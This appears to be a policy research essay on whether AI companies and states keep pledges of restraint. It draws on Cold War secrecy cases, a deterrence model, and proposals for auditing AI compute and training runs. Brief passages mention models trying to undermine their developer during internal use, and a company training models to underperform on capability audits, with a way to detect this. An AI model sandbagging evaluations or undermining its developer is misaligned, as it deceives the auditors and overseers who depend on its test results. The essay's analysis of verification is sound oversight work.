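- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and test its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

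The assessors can see material outsiders rarely get, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

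Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. As written, these terms protect unfavourable findings better than METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let the company redact any non-public information.

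Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes it does not meet Altman's commitment. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support him, because an employee would not normally need approval to talk to colleagues.

OpenAI linked the agreements to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies had signed on 29 September. OpenAI said that under the accord it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).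 The November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord's standard, which is much easier to meet than Altman's.

Neither standard would necessarily reveal whether OpenAI keeps to a pause. METR will see monitoring records from the largest run, which might show when the run stopped and restarted. But none of the four published tasks includes checking that OpenAI has stopped training when it says it has.

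## What concealed demonstrations told rivals, and whether they deterred

OpenAI published what its unreleased model had proved but kept the model private. Governments with secret weapons face a similar choice, because a weapon cannot deter rivals who do not know about it but may lose its advantage once they do. A pledge of restraint gives governments another reason for secrecy.

### When states reveal a secret weapon

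Green and Long's theory concerns what they call clandestine capabilities. The defence analyst Thomas Mahnken quotes their definition in *Selective Disclosure* (2020): countermeasures can sharply reduce the value of such a capability, usually because it exploits a weakness that the enemy can fix. An electronic method of disabling missiles, for example, may stop working once the enemy learns of it, whereas a tank will still work. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. A spy ring revealed the secret, and Green and Long write that the United States took years to recover some of what it had lost.

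A rival will probably not believe a state that simply claims to have a capability. A demonstration is more convincing but reveals more about the capability. Most earlier scholars concluded that states had little reason to reveal such secrets. Green and Long argue that this is less true in a long peacetime competition, where a state may gain more from influencing rivals and allies than it would lose in a war that may never come.

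The theory predicts that a state's choice to reveal or conceal a capability depends on whether the capability is unique and how quickly and cheaply the rival could respond. A state loses less by revealing a capability if it has, or could develop, another way of doing the same job.

Two American decisions from the 1980s illustrate the extremes. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because it would have been hard to replace and fairly easy to counter. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that the Soviet government was lying about the incident. Revealing this capability carried less risk because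 the United States had other means of interception, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. Both decisions fit the theory, although the evidence for CANOPY WING comes from a hostile intelligence service. The theory's main test is a single extended case, the Cold War competition over submarines.

A state can sometimes avoid the trade-off by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth was real while feeding it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. The naval strategist James Holmes recommends this approach in *Article Review 145* (2020). He adds that forces may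 use a weapon badly if complete secrecy keeps them from practising with it under realistic conditions.

The United States disclosed stealth in a less orderly way than the theory suggests. Mahnken recounts that the American press reported the research in 1975. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, announced the technology during the 1980 election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel a bomber. The Pentagon then hid the first operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, until 1988, five years after it entered service. Domestic politics and a growing budget affected the timing of these disclosures at least as much as any plan to influence Moscow.

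### The spread of technology

A rival may copy a capability instead of countering it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues debate this danger with Green and Long in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). A successful demonstration proves that a capability is possible, which can help anyone deciding whether to attempt it, including states it was never meant to impress. This is a serious objection to a theory about two rivals, because a state might correctly judge that its main adversary will respond slowly and still regret the demonstration when a third country builds the same capability.

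Hiding the mechanism only partly limits what rivals learn, because they still learn that a method exists. That knowledge alone may be enough to start a rival programme. India's 1974 test gave Pakistan no bomb design but made its bomb programme more urgent.

The theory also needs an addition to explain broken or evaded pledges, because most of the weapons involved are not clandestine capabilities in Green and Long's sense. Knowing that a country can explode a nuclear device does not help anyone stop the bomb from working, and Russia's 9M729 missile would work even if NATO knew about it. Militarily, these states had less reason for secrecy than the owner of a jamming technique, but their promises gave them another reason, as did the wish to keep a rival bound by the same agreement.

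### Acts that are visible but unacknowledged

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that states can communicate through covert action, and they tested this argument on Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Using declassified records, they found that rivals and local allies noticed the secret aid and drew conclusions about how determined its sender was. In Angola, each superpower judged the other's commitment by changes in the amount of aid.

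This is good evidence that a secret act can carry a message, but it is less clear what the message was. O'Rourke objects that the case studies sometimes seem circular, because a covert intervention mainly communicates that the state was willing to intervene covertly. She asks whether it can also show that the state would take some other, open action. American aid also did not keep the Soviet-backed side from taking power in Angola.

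Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, question whether such operations were secret. Covert action is usually defined by "plausible deniability", meaning that a government can credibly deny involvement. They argue that many famous operations failed this test, and that some worked anyway because a government can be seen to act without acknowledging it. British officials recognised this difference in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove it was British, and "deniable" if ministers thought they could still disown it in Parliament or at the United Nations despite the evidence. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about one such operation, in Yemen, to send its leaders a Christmas card.

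By this distinction, whoever caused the 1979 flash acted almost untraceably, while Russia's missile was merely deniable once the United States had confronted Russia about it in 2013.

Messages of this kind can fail to reach the rival. Britain sent special forces on secret raids against Indonesia in the 1960s, but communications inside the Indonesian army were so poor that the raids did not have the deterrent effect London wanted. A state can also hint at more than it is doing. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain's foreign intelligence service was arming Afghan fighters, because a denial would have reduced the pressure on Moscow to negotiate. Britain was not doing as much as this implied. Such a hint takes almost no effort, so a sensible rival should give it much less weight than actual aid.

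### What a denial buys

A denial that nobody believes can still be useful, because it lets other governments avoid acting on what they know. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Cormac and Aldrich write that non-acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis. An acknowledged clash between Russian and American forces would have put both governments under pressure to respond.

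Concealment also gives allies a reason to wait. NATO's foreign ministers did not endorse the American finding on the 9M729 until more than five years after Washington raised the issue with Moscow. In 1979 the Carter administration avoided a decision about sanctions because no culprit had been identified. Cormac and Aldrich argue that Russia exploits this hesitation, because a large alliance struggles to agree on a response to something nobody has admitted.

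The pledge remains formally in force. This can benefit both sides if they prefer an imperfect agreement to none, but it may benefit the violator more. The INF Treaty kept the United States from testing its own ground-launched missiles while Russia was deploying one.

A state that denies an act cannot easily correct a rival who reads too much into it. Cormac and Aldrich warn that ambiguity may bring a short-term advantage but raise tension over time, as rumours multiply and the state loses control of how others interpret its conduct. Russia declared only 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017. Disbelief in that figure may have made its army look more formidable, but it also let NATO governments argue for preparing against a larger force than the one that took part.

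### Volt Typhoon

In a recent case, China publicly denied a hacking campaign but privately made something like an admission. The campaign, which security researchers named Volt Typhoon, targeted American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. The hackers once remained in the US electric grid for 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. American officials attribute the campaign to China and fear that it was meant to prepare for sabotage in a war over Taiwan. They distinguish it from Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against telephone companies that resembles spying the United States does itself.

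China had accepted a relevant but weak restraint. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Chinese and American members, agreed on voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace, which the General Assembly then endorsed. Under one of these norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to their obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its operation. An intruder who gains access and waits has arguably done neither, so the norm arguably allows preparation, as the test moratorium of 1958 did.

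China publicly denied responsibility. According to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, American officials were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame a criminal group. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the campaign at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December. CPO Magazine names the main participants as Nate Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, and Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry. The Chinese side reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the Americans concluded that China wanted to scare them out of intervening in a conflict there.

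This account rests on unnamed American sources. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage in which one of them called the Chinese remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation, though apparently not all, took the remarks as a tacit admission. heise's *Volt Typhoon* reports that the Americans had first warned that the attacks could be seen as an act of war, so the remarks may have been an evasive answer to an accusation. It also reports doubts about whether the Chinese government knew the full extent of the campaign. China rejected the report. A reader commenting on Schneier's post cited a headline from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that called it a "distortion of facts".

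If the account is right, the admission fits Green and Long's theory. Access to a computer network is a clandestine capability, because the network's owner can block it once it is discovered. But the Americans had already found some of the intrusions, so China gave up little by hinting at its role, and it could use the exposed operation to warn of others that remained hidden. Hinting in private also left Washington free not to retaliate.

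The Americans evidently perceived a threat, but that does not show that it deterred them. According to CPO Magazine, officials briefed the incoming Trump administration, but none of the reports describes a resulting change in policy towards Taiwan. Only a war there could show whether the United States would stay out of it.

### Demonstrations that exaggerate

Secrecy also lets a government appear more capable than it is. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army ran four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment, an interceptor designed to destroy a ballistic missile warhead by colliding with it. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not be steered precisely enough to hit the target, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history. The fourth test, in 1984, produced the first successful collision.

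In August 1993 the *New York Times* reported that officials had rigged that test. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* relayed the claim of four former Reagan administration officials that a programme of deception had misled Congress and helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering American missile defences. The Independent repeated the claim that engineers had hidden radio beacons in the two missiles to guarantee that they met.

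Congress asked its auditors to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that there had been a plan to influence Soviet perceptions by making near misses look like hits. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. In the fourth test the interceptor did hit the target, and the collision rather than an explosive charge destroyed it. The interceptor had found the target with its own infrared sensor and had not followed a beacon.

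GAO did not clear the Pentagon completely. Engineers had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect, which GAO considered reasonable because the engineers had doubts about the sensor. But the Pentagon did not tell Congress about this or about the deception plan. The successful test proved that a collision was possible under favourable conditions, but outsiders who did not know the conditions could easily have thought it proved more.

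GAO found that the hit was real, which undermines the claim that faking it changed Soviet spending. Other false information, or the hit itself, could still have had an effect. The figure of tens of billions comes only from anonymous officials, who had reason to view the supposedly successful scheme favorably.

Stealth offers somewhat better evidence that a demonstration can make a rival spend money. Mahnken reports that after the United States deployed the F-117, the Soviet Union increased its air-defence budget by 8 per cent a year. However, the Soviet Union had always given air defence a high priority, and the timing alone cannot separate the effect of stealth from that of other American aircraft and missiles. Extra spending is also not proof of deterrence, because a rival can build more radars without giving up anything it planned to do.

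Mahnken recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities that do not exist, or display abandoned projects so that rivals waste money on them. He also advises scepticism about Chinese and Russian weapons that seem too good to be true. The two recommendations are in tension, because a government known to exaggerate will find it harder to convince anyone when it shows a real capability.

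### How rivals responded

Rivals' responses ranged from silence to leaving a treaty:

| Case | Pledge | Act | Who knew at the time | Denial or relabelling | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1960–61 | Test moratorium; promise of notice before resuming | 35 very small nuclear experiments | A few American officials and scientists | Undisclosed; classed as laboratory work | None known |
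| Soviet Union, 1961 | Conditional halt to testing | Almost 50 tests, one of 50 megatons | Everyone | None; announced | American tests, then the treaty of 1963 |
| India, 1974 | Peaceful use of Canadian and American supplies | Underground nuclear explosion | Everyone | "Peaceful" explosion | Pakistan hurried its programme; suppliers tightened their rules |
| South Africa, 1977 | Assurance to Carter, after discovery | Prepared a test but did not carry it out | Soviet Union, then Western governments | Denied any plan for a nuclear explosive | Joint pressure; South Africa abandoned the site |
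| Flash of 1979 (Israel suspected) | 1963 treaty; Israel's promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons | Probable nuclear explosion | United States and close allies; public after a month | No government has admitted it | Washington left the question open |
| Homing Overlay, 1983–84 | Not at issue | Missile interception tests with a deception plan for the first two | Pentagon; Soviet Union was the intended audience | Plan to present misses as hits | Extra Soviet spending, alleged by anonymous officials |
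| USA-193, 2008 | None | United States shot down a failing satellite | Everyone | Safety measure | Chinese and Russian concern |
| China's anti-satellite launches, 2007–14 | None; China opposed an arms race in space | Destroyed a satellite, then fired without hitting one | United States | Later launches called missile defence or science | Mostly silence, then a public accusation in 2014 |
| 9M729 missile | INF Treaty | Tested and deployed a missile of banned range, by the American account | United States, then NATO; public from 2014 | Denied the range | United States left the treaty and built its own missiles |
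| Zapad-2017 | Vienna Document | About 45,000 troops by outside estimates | NATO, approximately | 12,700 declared | Protests and inflated estimates |
| Allied Resolve, 2022 | Vienna Document | Nearly 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus | Everyone | Called an exercise | Warnings and a formal request for an explanation |
| Lop Nur, 2020 (alleged) | Signature of the test ban; moratorium | Possible small nuclear explosion | United States, by its account | Denied | Public accusation in 2026; American testing under discussion |
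| Volt Typhoon | Voluntary UN norm | Intrusions into American infrastructure | United States and private researchers | Denied in public; possibly admitted in private | Public attribution and a private warning |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Call for a slower industry; later a six-week delay | Rapid progress with unreleased models | Staff and METR; the public in part | None, but much evidence redacted | OpenAI promised similar access for evaluators |
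| OpenAI, 2026 | Temporary training pauses | Published proofs from an unreleased model | Everyone, except for the model's identity and dates | None | Some mathematicians called for a boycott |

### Evidence of deterrence

Showing that a demonstration deterred a rival requires evidence that the rival was considering some action, knew about the demonstration and held back because of it. Such evidence usually has to come from records inside the rival government, and none of the cases in the table has it.

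Rivals often learned what the demonstration showed, and they frequently responded by arming themselves, as the United States did after the Soviet tests of 1961 and Pakistan did after India's test. These reactions show that rivals believed the demonstrations, which is only part of what deterrence requires.

The submarine competition comes closer to showing deterrence. Holmes describes how Soviet missile submarines, which had once patrolled fairly near the American coast, withdrew to protected waters close to home as Western tracking improved. Fear of American tracking was probably one cause among several. Soviet missiles were also gaining range, so the submarines no longer had to come near the coast, and Soviet commanders had long preferred a defensive arrangement.

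Elsewhere, sources mainly assert that demonstrations deterred rivals. Cormac and Aldrich say that Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 partly to show its resolve to Iran, and that the signal worked only if nobody believed Israel's denials. Iran may well have understood the signal, but it continued to enrich uranium. A Chinese expert told Sooi that the option of a destructive anti-satellite test had deterrent value, but the expert was describing a policy rather than an observed result.

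A rival's failure to retaliate is also easy to mistake for deterrence. The United States said little about Chinese missile launches and left the 1979 flash unexplained, but in both cases it had reasons for silence unrelated to fear of the weapon.

The clearest example of a government backing down is South Africa in 1977, when foreign pressure led the would-be tester, rather than a rival, to give way. Successful deterrence can be hard to document because its result is that something did not happen, so the lack of proof does not show that hidden demonstrations never deter. But it is a reason to treat claims of success with more suspicion than they usually receive, particularly when they come from the people who ran the operation.

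### Why AI demonstrations are different

Unlike most nuclear tests, an AI result can attract customers, investors and staff, so a developer may have good reason to publish even if it does not care what its rivals think. Publicity is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to influence them. A company that disowned a result such as a mathematical proof would usually lose most of the commercial benefit, whereas a government that disowns a nuclear test may still impress a rival's intelligence service. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld evidence selectively rather than disavowing a capability.

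With its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI revealed an effect and hid the mechanism, as the United States did with stealth. The main risk was that a competitor would try to build a model that could do the same. Green and Long emphasise a different risk, that rivals will develop countermeasures, but a competitor cannot defend itself against a mathematical proof. Anthropic gave the danger of imitation as a reason for redacting METR's report. This concern is stronger for AI than for most weapons, because the leading American companies are only months apart and can draw on similar methods.

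There is also some direct evidence of how AI developers react to one another's apparent successes. OpenAI said it started the Navier–Stokes work after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. If so, an unconfirmed report of a rival's capability prompted OpenAI to start a large effort to match it, rather than deterring the company, before anyone had published a result.

Governments are a more plausible audience for deterrence, since a state might hesitate to attack a country whose companies have models that excel at hacking or code-breaking. But the companies do not control what their governments would do with such models, and they make no threats in their announcements. No public evidence shows that these announcements have deterred another government from doing anything.

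## What can be verified, and how pledges of restraint give way

Rivals often learned of a hidden demonstration but did little about it, partly because a government may know that another has broken a promise without being able to prove it. Anyone tempted to break a pledge can take that into account.

### When a violation pays

Suppose that one violation is worth g to the violator, that the pledge is worth v to it in every period the pledge lasts, and that a proven violation ends the pledge for good. Let p be the probability that others catch the violator and prove what it did. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one, so that with δ = 0.9 a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now. All the future periods together are worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1−δ). The violation does not pay if

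g ≤ p · δ · v / (1 − δ)

With g = 3, v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the future of the pledge is worth 9. The expected loss from a violation is 9p, so violating brings no net gain once p reaches one third.

Suppose a government would gain 3 by violating the pledge and lose 9 if the pledge ended. Its rival has a 0.5 probability of seeing the violation but only a 0.2 probability of being able to prove it. If seeing it were enough to end the pledge, the violator would expect to lose 4.5 and would hold back. Because only proof ends the pledge, it expects to lose 1.8 and comes out 1.2 ahead by cheating. Better sensors would not help much unless they also produced evidence that other governments accepted.

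Governments can also act on suspicion. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list possible responses to ambiguous evidence: asking for an explanation, investigating one site or group more closely, demanding more intrusive checks, ordering a temporary shutdown, and imposing part of a penalty. In the example, there is a 0.3 chance that the rival sees the violation but cannot prove it. A penalty of 4 in those cases would add 1.2 to the expected loss, raising it to 3, just enough to deter. But this approach would sometimes penalize innocent parties too.

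Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a related condition from a model of two states, one of which can secretly arm while the other watches. Arming may fail, and a state that succeeds reveals it at once because it wants to use its new power in bargaining. If an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, and monitoring has a 25 per cent chance of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the chance of exposure in that period is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 per cent. The assumption that a successful state reveals its new power suits a state building an arsenal to coerce its neighbours, but not the secret experiments at Los Alamos or the flash of 1979, where whoever was responsible succeeded and kept quiet. In such cases, only monitoring or a leak can reveal the violation.

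### False alarms

Monitoring can also point to the wrong party. Suppose that 5 per cent of rivals cheat, and that monitoring catches half of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 rivals, it would flag 25 of the 50 cheats and 47 or 48 of the 950 honest ones, so only about 34 per cent of the rivals flagged would have cheated.

A cautious government might wait until two independent systems both raised an alarm. With the same error rates, both would flag 12 or 13 cheats and only two or three honest rivals, so about 84 per cent of the double alarms would be true. But requiring both alarms would catch only a quarter of the cheats. In the earlier example, a violation is worthwhile unless the chance of proof is at least a third, so this standard would make cheating worthwhile.

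A government that abandoned the pledge at every alarm would also fail to deter. An honest rival would then have a 5 per cent chance of losing the pledge in each period. At the start of a period, the pledge would be worth about 6.9 to the rival instead of 10, because it would probably not last as long. Cheating would raise the chance of losing it by 45 percentage points, from 5 to 50 per cent. The expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.9, or about 2.8, which is less than the gain of 3. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model. They say that a modest rate would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, since parties that comply may be punished anyway.

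### What inspection gives away

Closer inspection makes both kinds of error less likely, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection close enough to prove compliance may also expose things the inspected side has to protect. An arms control deal must reveal enough to reassure one side without giving that side a military advantage over the other, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. They show that without this trade-off, two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state could allow closer inspection until cheating became impossible to hide.

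Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, whose job was to hide the weapons work. The same office guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and this false alarm contributed to the 2003 invasion.

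Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that if France found out, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers agreed to limit only large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

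The United States first proposed that the INF Treaty allow inspections of any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty reduced the problem by giving inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk, after concluding that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. How severe the trade-off is therefore depends partly on what leaders choose to believe, which makes the theory harder to test. If a government rejects inspectors, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it feared exposing its secrets or did not want a deal.

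A state that accuses another faces a similar choice. Publishing its evidence may help the violator work out where the evidence came from and hide the next violation better, but withholding it gives other governments less reason to believe the accusation. Coats suspected that Russia asked for more details about the 9M729 missile to learn how the evidence was obtained and hide violations better. This is one reason a state can be much more likely to see a violation than to prove it.

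For AI companies, the main danger of disclosure is imitation. Outsiders cannot judge how fast a company is improving its models without learning something about its methods that a competitor could use. Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions of METR's report in a statement published by ETV Bharat, calling the choice "a tradeoff". Anthropic's own reports present the same difficulty. METR noted that the company's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and signs of acceleration that the company monitored itself. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

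Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party who sees everything but reports only whether the inspected side has complied. Both sides must trust this monitor to be honest and keep secrets. An AI evaluator comes close to this role, but the company usually chooses the evaluator and negotiates what it may publish. The public, for whom the evaluator is supposedly checking, has no say in either.

### How to check a promise about AI

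Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, consider rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. A verifier would have to check that a developer has described its declared work accurately and that it is doing no other work on that scale, in known or hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit the weaker check, so excellent records of declared training runs are of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

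| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Exists or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of computing use | How a developer divides its computing power between training, research and customers | Better algorithms; false figures, unless someone audits them | Some legal notification and voluntary figures exist; audited minimum shares are a proposal |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Where large clusters are and whether their activity matches the declared work | Small experiments; the purpose of the work | Some chip security features exist; most of the monitoring system is a proposal |
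| Records of training runs | When a run stopped and started, and whether it produced the declared model | Runs that nobody declared; how staff use the finished model | Developers keep records; independent replay is a proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, internal use and research practices | Whatever their contract excludes | Exist in limited form |

Computing power is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, because the most advanced chips are specialised and fill large buildings, while a training method can fit on a memory stick. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In August 2026 AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed going much further by requiring American companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serving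 customers and 25 per cent to safety research. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check these percentages.

The proposal also identifies ways a company could get round these rules. It could pay another firm to generate training data on computers that counted as serving customers, or train new models on records of what its customers did. AI Futures Project would ban both. It would also require companies to publish nearly all their safety research, so a company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would give the results to its competitors. Auditors would then not need to decide what each experiment was for. But companies might keep their best code and methods out of their safety research, which would make it less useful.

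The Indian Express reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so even accurate figures on computing power would not have revealed it. AI Futures Project also wants auditors to test the capabilities of unreleased models. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests, but AI Futures Project argues that auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

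Sensors could help to find undeclared work inside a known data centre. A verifier would estimate from power use how much computing the chips had done, then subtract what the developer had declared. If the estimate for a centre with 100,000 chips is accurate to within 5 per cent, 5,000 chips could be doing undeclared work without anyone noticing, enough for a training run that Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale. A verifier could also attach devices that record the data passing between chips. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but a verifier would have to trust that the manufacturer had not left a way round them.

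To check a training run, the verifier would repeat randomly chosen parts of it on secure computers, using training data and intermediate versions of the model that the developer had kept. The results may differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and the total can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. A developer could try to disguise cheating as rounding differences. Developers can avoid these differences when running a finished model by using whole-number arithmetic. Exact repetition is possible in training too, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on a system that gave exactly the same results each time.

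A pause in training should be easier to check than most rules, because the verifier only has to confirm that the chips aren't doing forbidden training, not find out everything they are doing. The training pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 were harder to check than that, because each allowed some training to continue and nobody outside the company was responsible for confirming when the rest stopped.

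None of these methods works well for clusters below a certain size. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 advanced AI chips of the same generation, so a rule that covered clusters of a few dozen AI chips would have to extend to the market for home computers. Baker and colleagues consider this too intrusive. They also accept that a powerful model may need few chips to do harm once trained, so even a perfect record of large training runs would miss some dangerous uses.

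People may notice things that machines miss. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could be ready soonest because they need no new or complex technology. Many kinds of people may know about a large secret project, from researchers to suppliers of chips and electricity. How well the schemes work depends on how many of those people are involved and how loyal they are. Sydney Von Arx, whose objections to OpenAI's arrangements were reported by Boise State Public Radio, also values interviews because employees point out what evaluators are missing. Under OpenAI's current terms, interviews may be the part of an evaluator's work that the company controls most closely.

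Of the four checks, only embedded evaluators can directly examine a company's private use of its own models. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, for example, Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine the company during internal use. Such investigations mainly assess whether the models are safe, so a company could pass all of them while breaking a promise to slow down.

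Courts may eventually provide access that companies cannot negotiate away. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the attack on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In such a lawsuit, the state can usually demand internal documents. But litigation is slow, and courts examine a company's past conduct rather than whether it is keeping a promise now.

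Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, said that many of the technologies they described had yet to be built or seriously tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that many of the ideal technical checks were not yet feasible, but argued that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Inspections could begin much sooner than new chips could arrive. But inspectors would see more of what companies and governments want to protect, so relying on them would worsen the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

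### State pledges on military AI

Governments have made few specific promises about military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had earlier led a broader political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China did not. Neither text is legally binding, and neither provides for inspections.

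The Lima statement would be extremely difficult to verify. To show that no machine could order a launch, each country would have to open its closely guarded nuclear command system to inspection, and an enemy who understood that system might be able to disable it. A country could also test an automatic launch system entirely on computers, leaving nothing for a satellite or seismometer to detect. In the inequality, p is therefore close to zero, and the threat of exposure can do almost nothing to keep countries to the pledge.

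The pledge may hold anyway, because neither leader has an obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision for him. If g is zero or negative, the inequality is satisfied even when nobody is watching. The statement would then be useful as reassurance, but neither side would be giving up much. The difficult cases would concern what counts as human control. An officer with four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would formally be in control, and both governments could automate much of the process without admitting that they had broken the pledge.

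Other military AI would probably escape the checks designed for large models. Baker and colleagues note that small systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and software for guiding a drone does not need thousands of chips to run. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian product. Military AI is more like a cyber weapon, since it is small and resembles civilian products. The interwar powers faced a milder version of this problem with aircraft, since a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers.

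### Four ways a pledge can fail

Exposure can end a pledge by making a violation too obvious for the other parties to tolerate, as eventually happened with the 9M729 missile. It can also save a pledge, as in 1977, when the Soviet Union discovered South Africa's test site and foreign pressure stopped the test. The outcomes differed partly because South Africa had not yet exploded anything and could back down without admitting what it had planned.

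An unproven accusation weakens a pledge more slowly. The other parties cannot tell whether the accused is still keeping it, and the accuser gains a reason to leave. The evidence about Lop Nur is so thin that both sides can claim it supports them. The signals the monitoring network recorded were too faint to identify, so Small Wars Journal's *Testing “On An Equal Basis” or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026) goes too far in arguing that the network's data prove China did not carry out an explosive test.

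A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety. In 2024 Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, said it had not kept the promise, and Sam Altman responded by reaffirming it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. An audit of the company's computing use could have settled the dispute if everyone agreed on what counted as safety research.

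That agreement is often missing, and a pledge can lose most of its force while its wording stays the same. In 1958 the Livermore laboratory ran a safety experiment called Neptune, expecting a yield of nothing or at most about 10 tons. Small Wars Journal recounts that it yielded 115 tons and left a crater, and that the laboratory later called it a "cratering experiment". AI companies have more freedom than the laboratory had, because they write both the promise and the definitions. Altman's "employee-like access" has so far meant access to selected material and approved employees. More instruments would not solve this, because the two sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the pledge allowed it.

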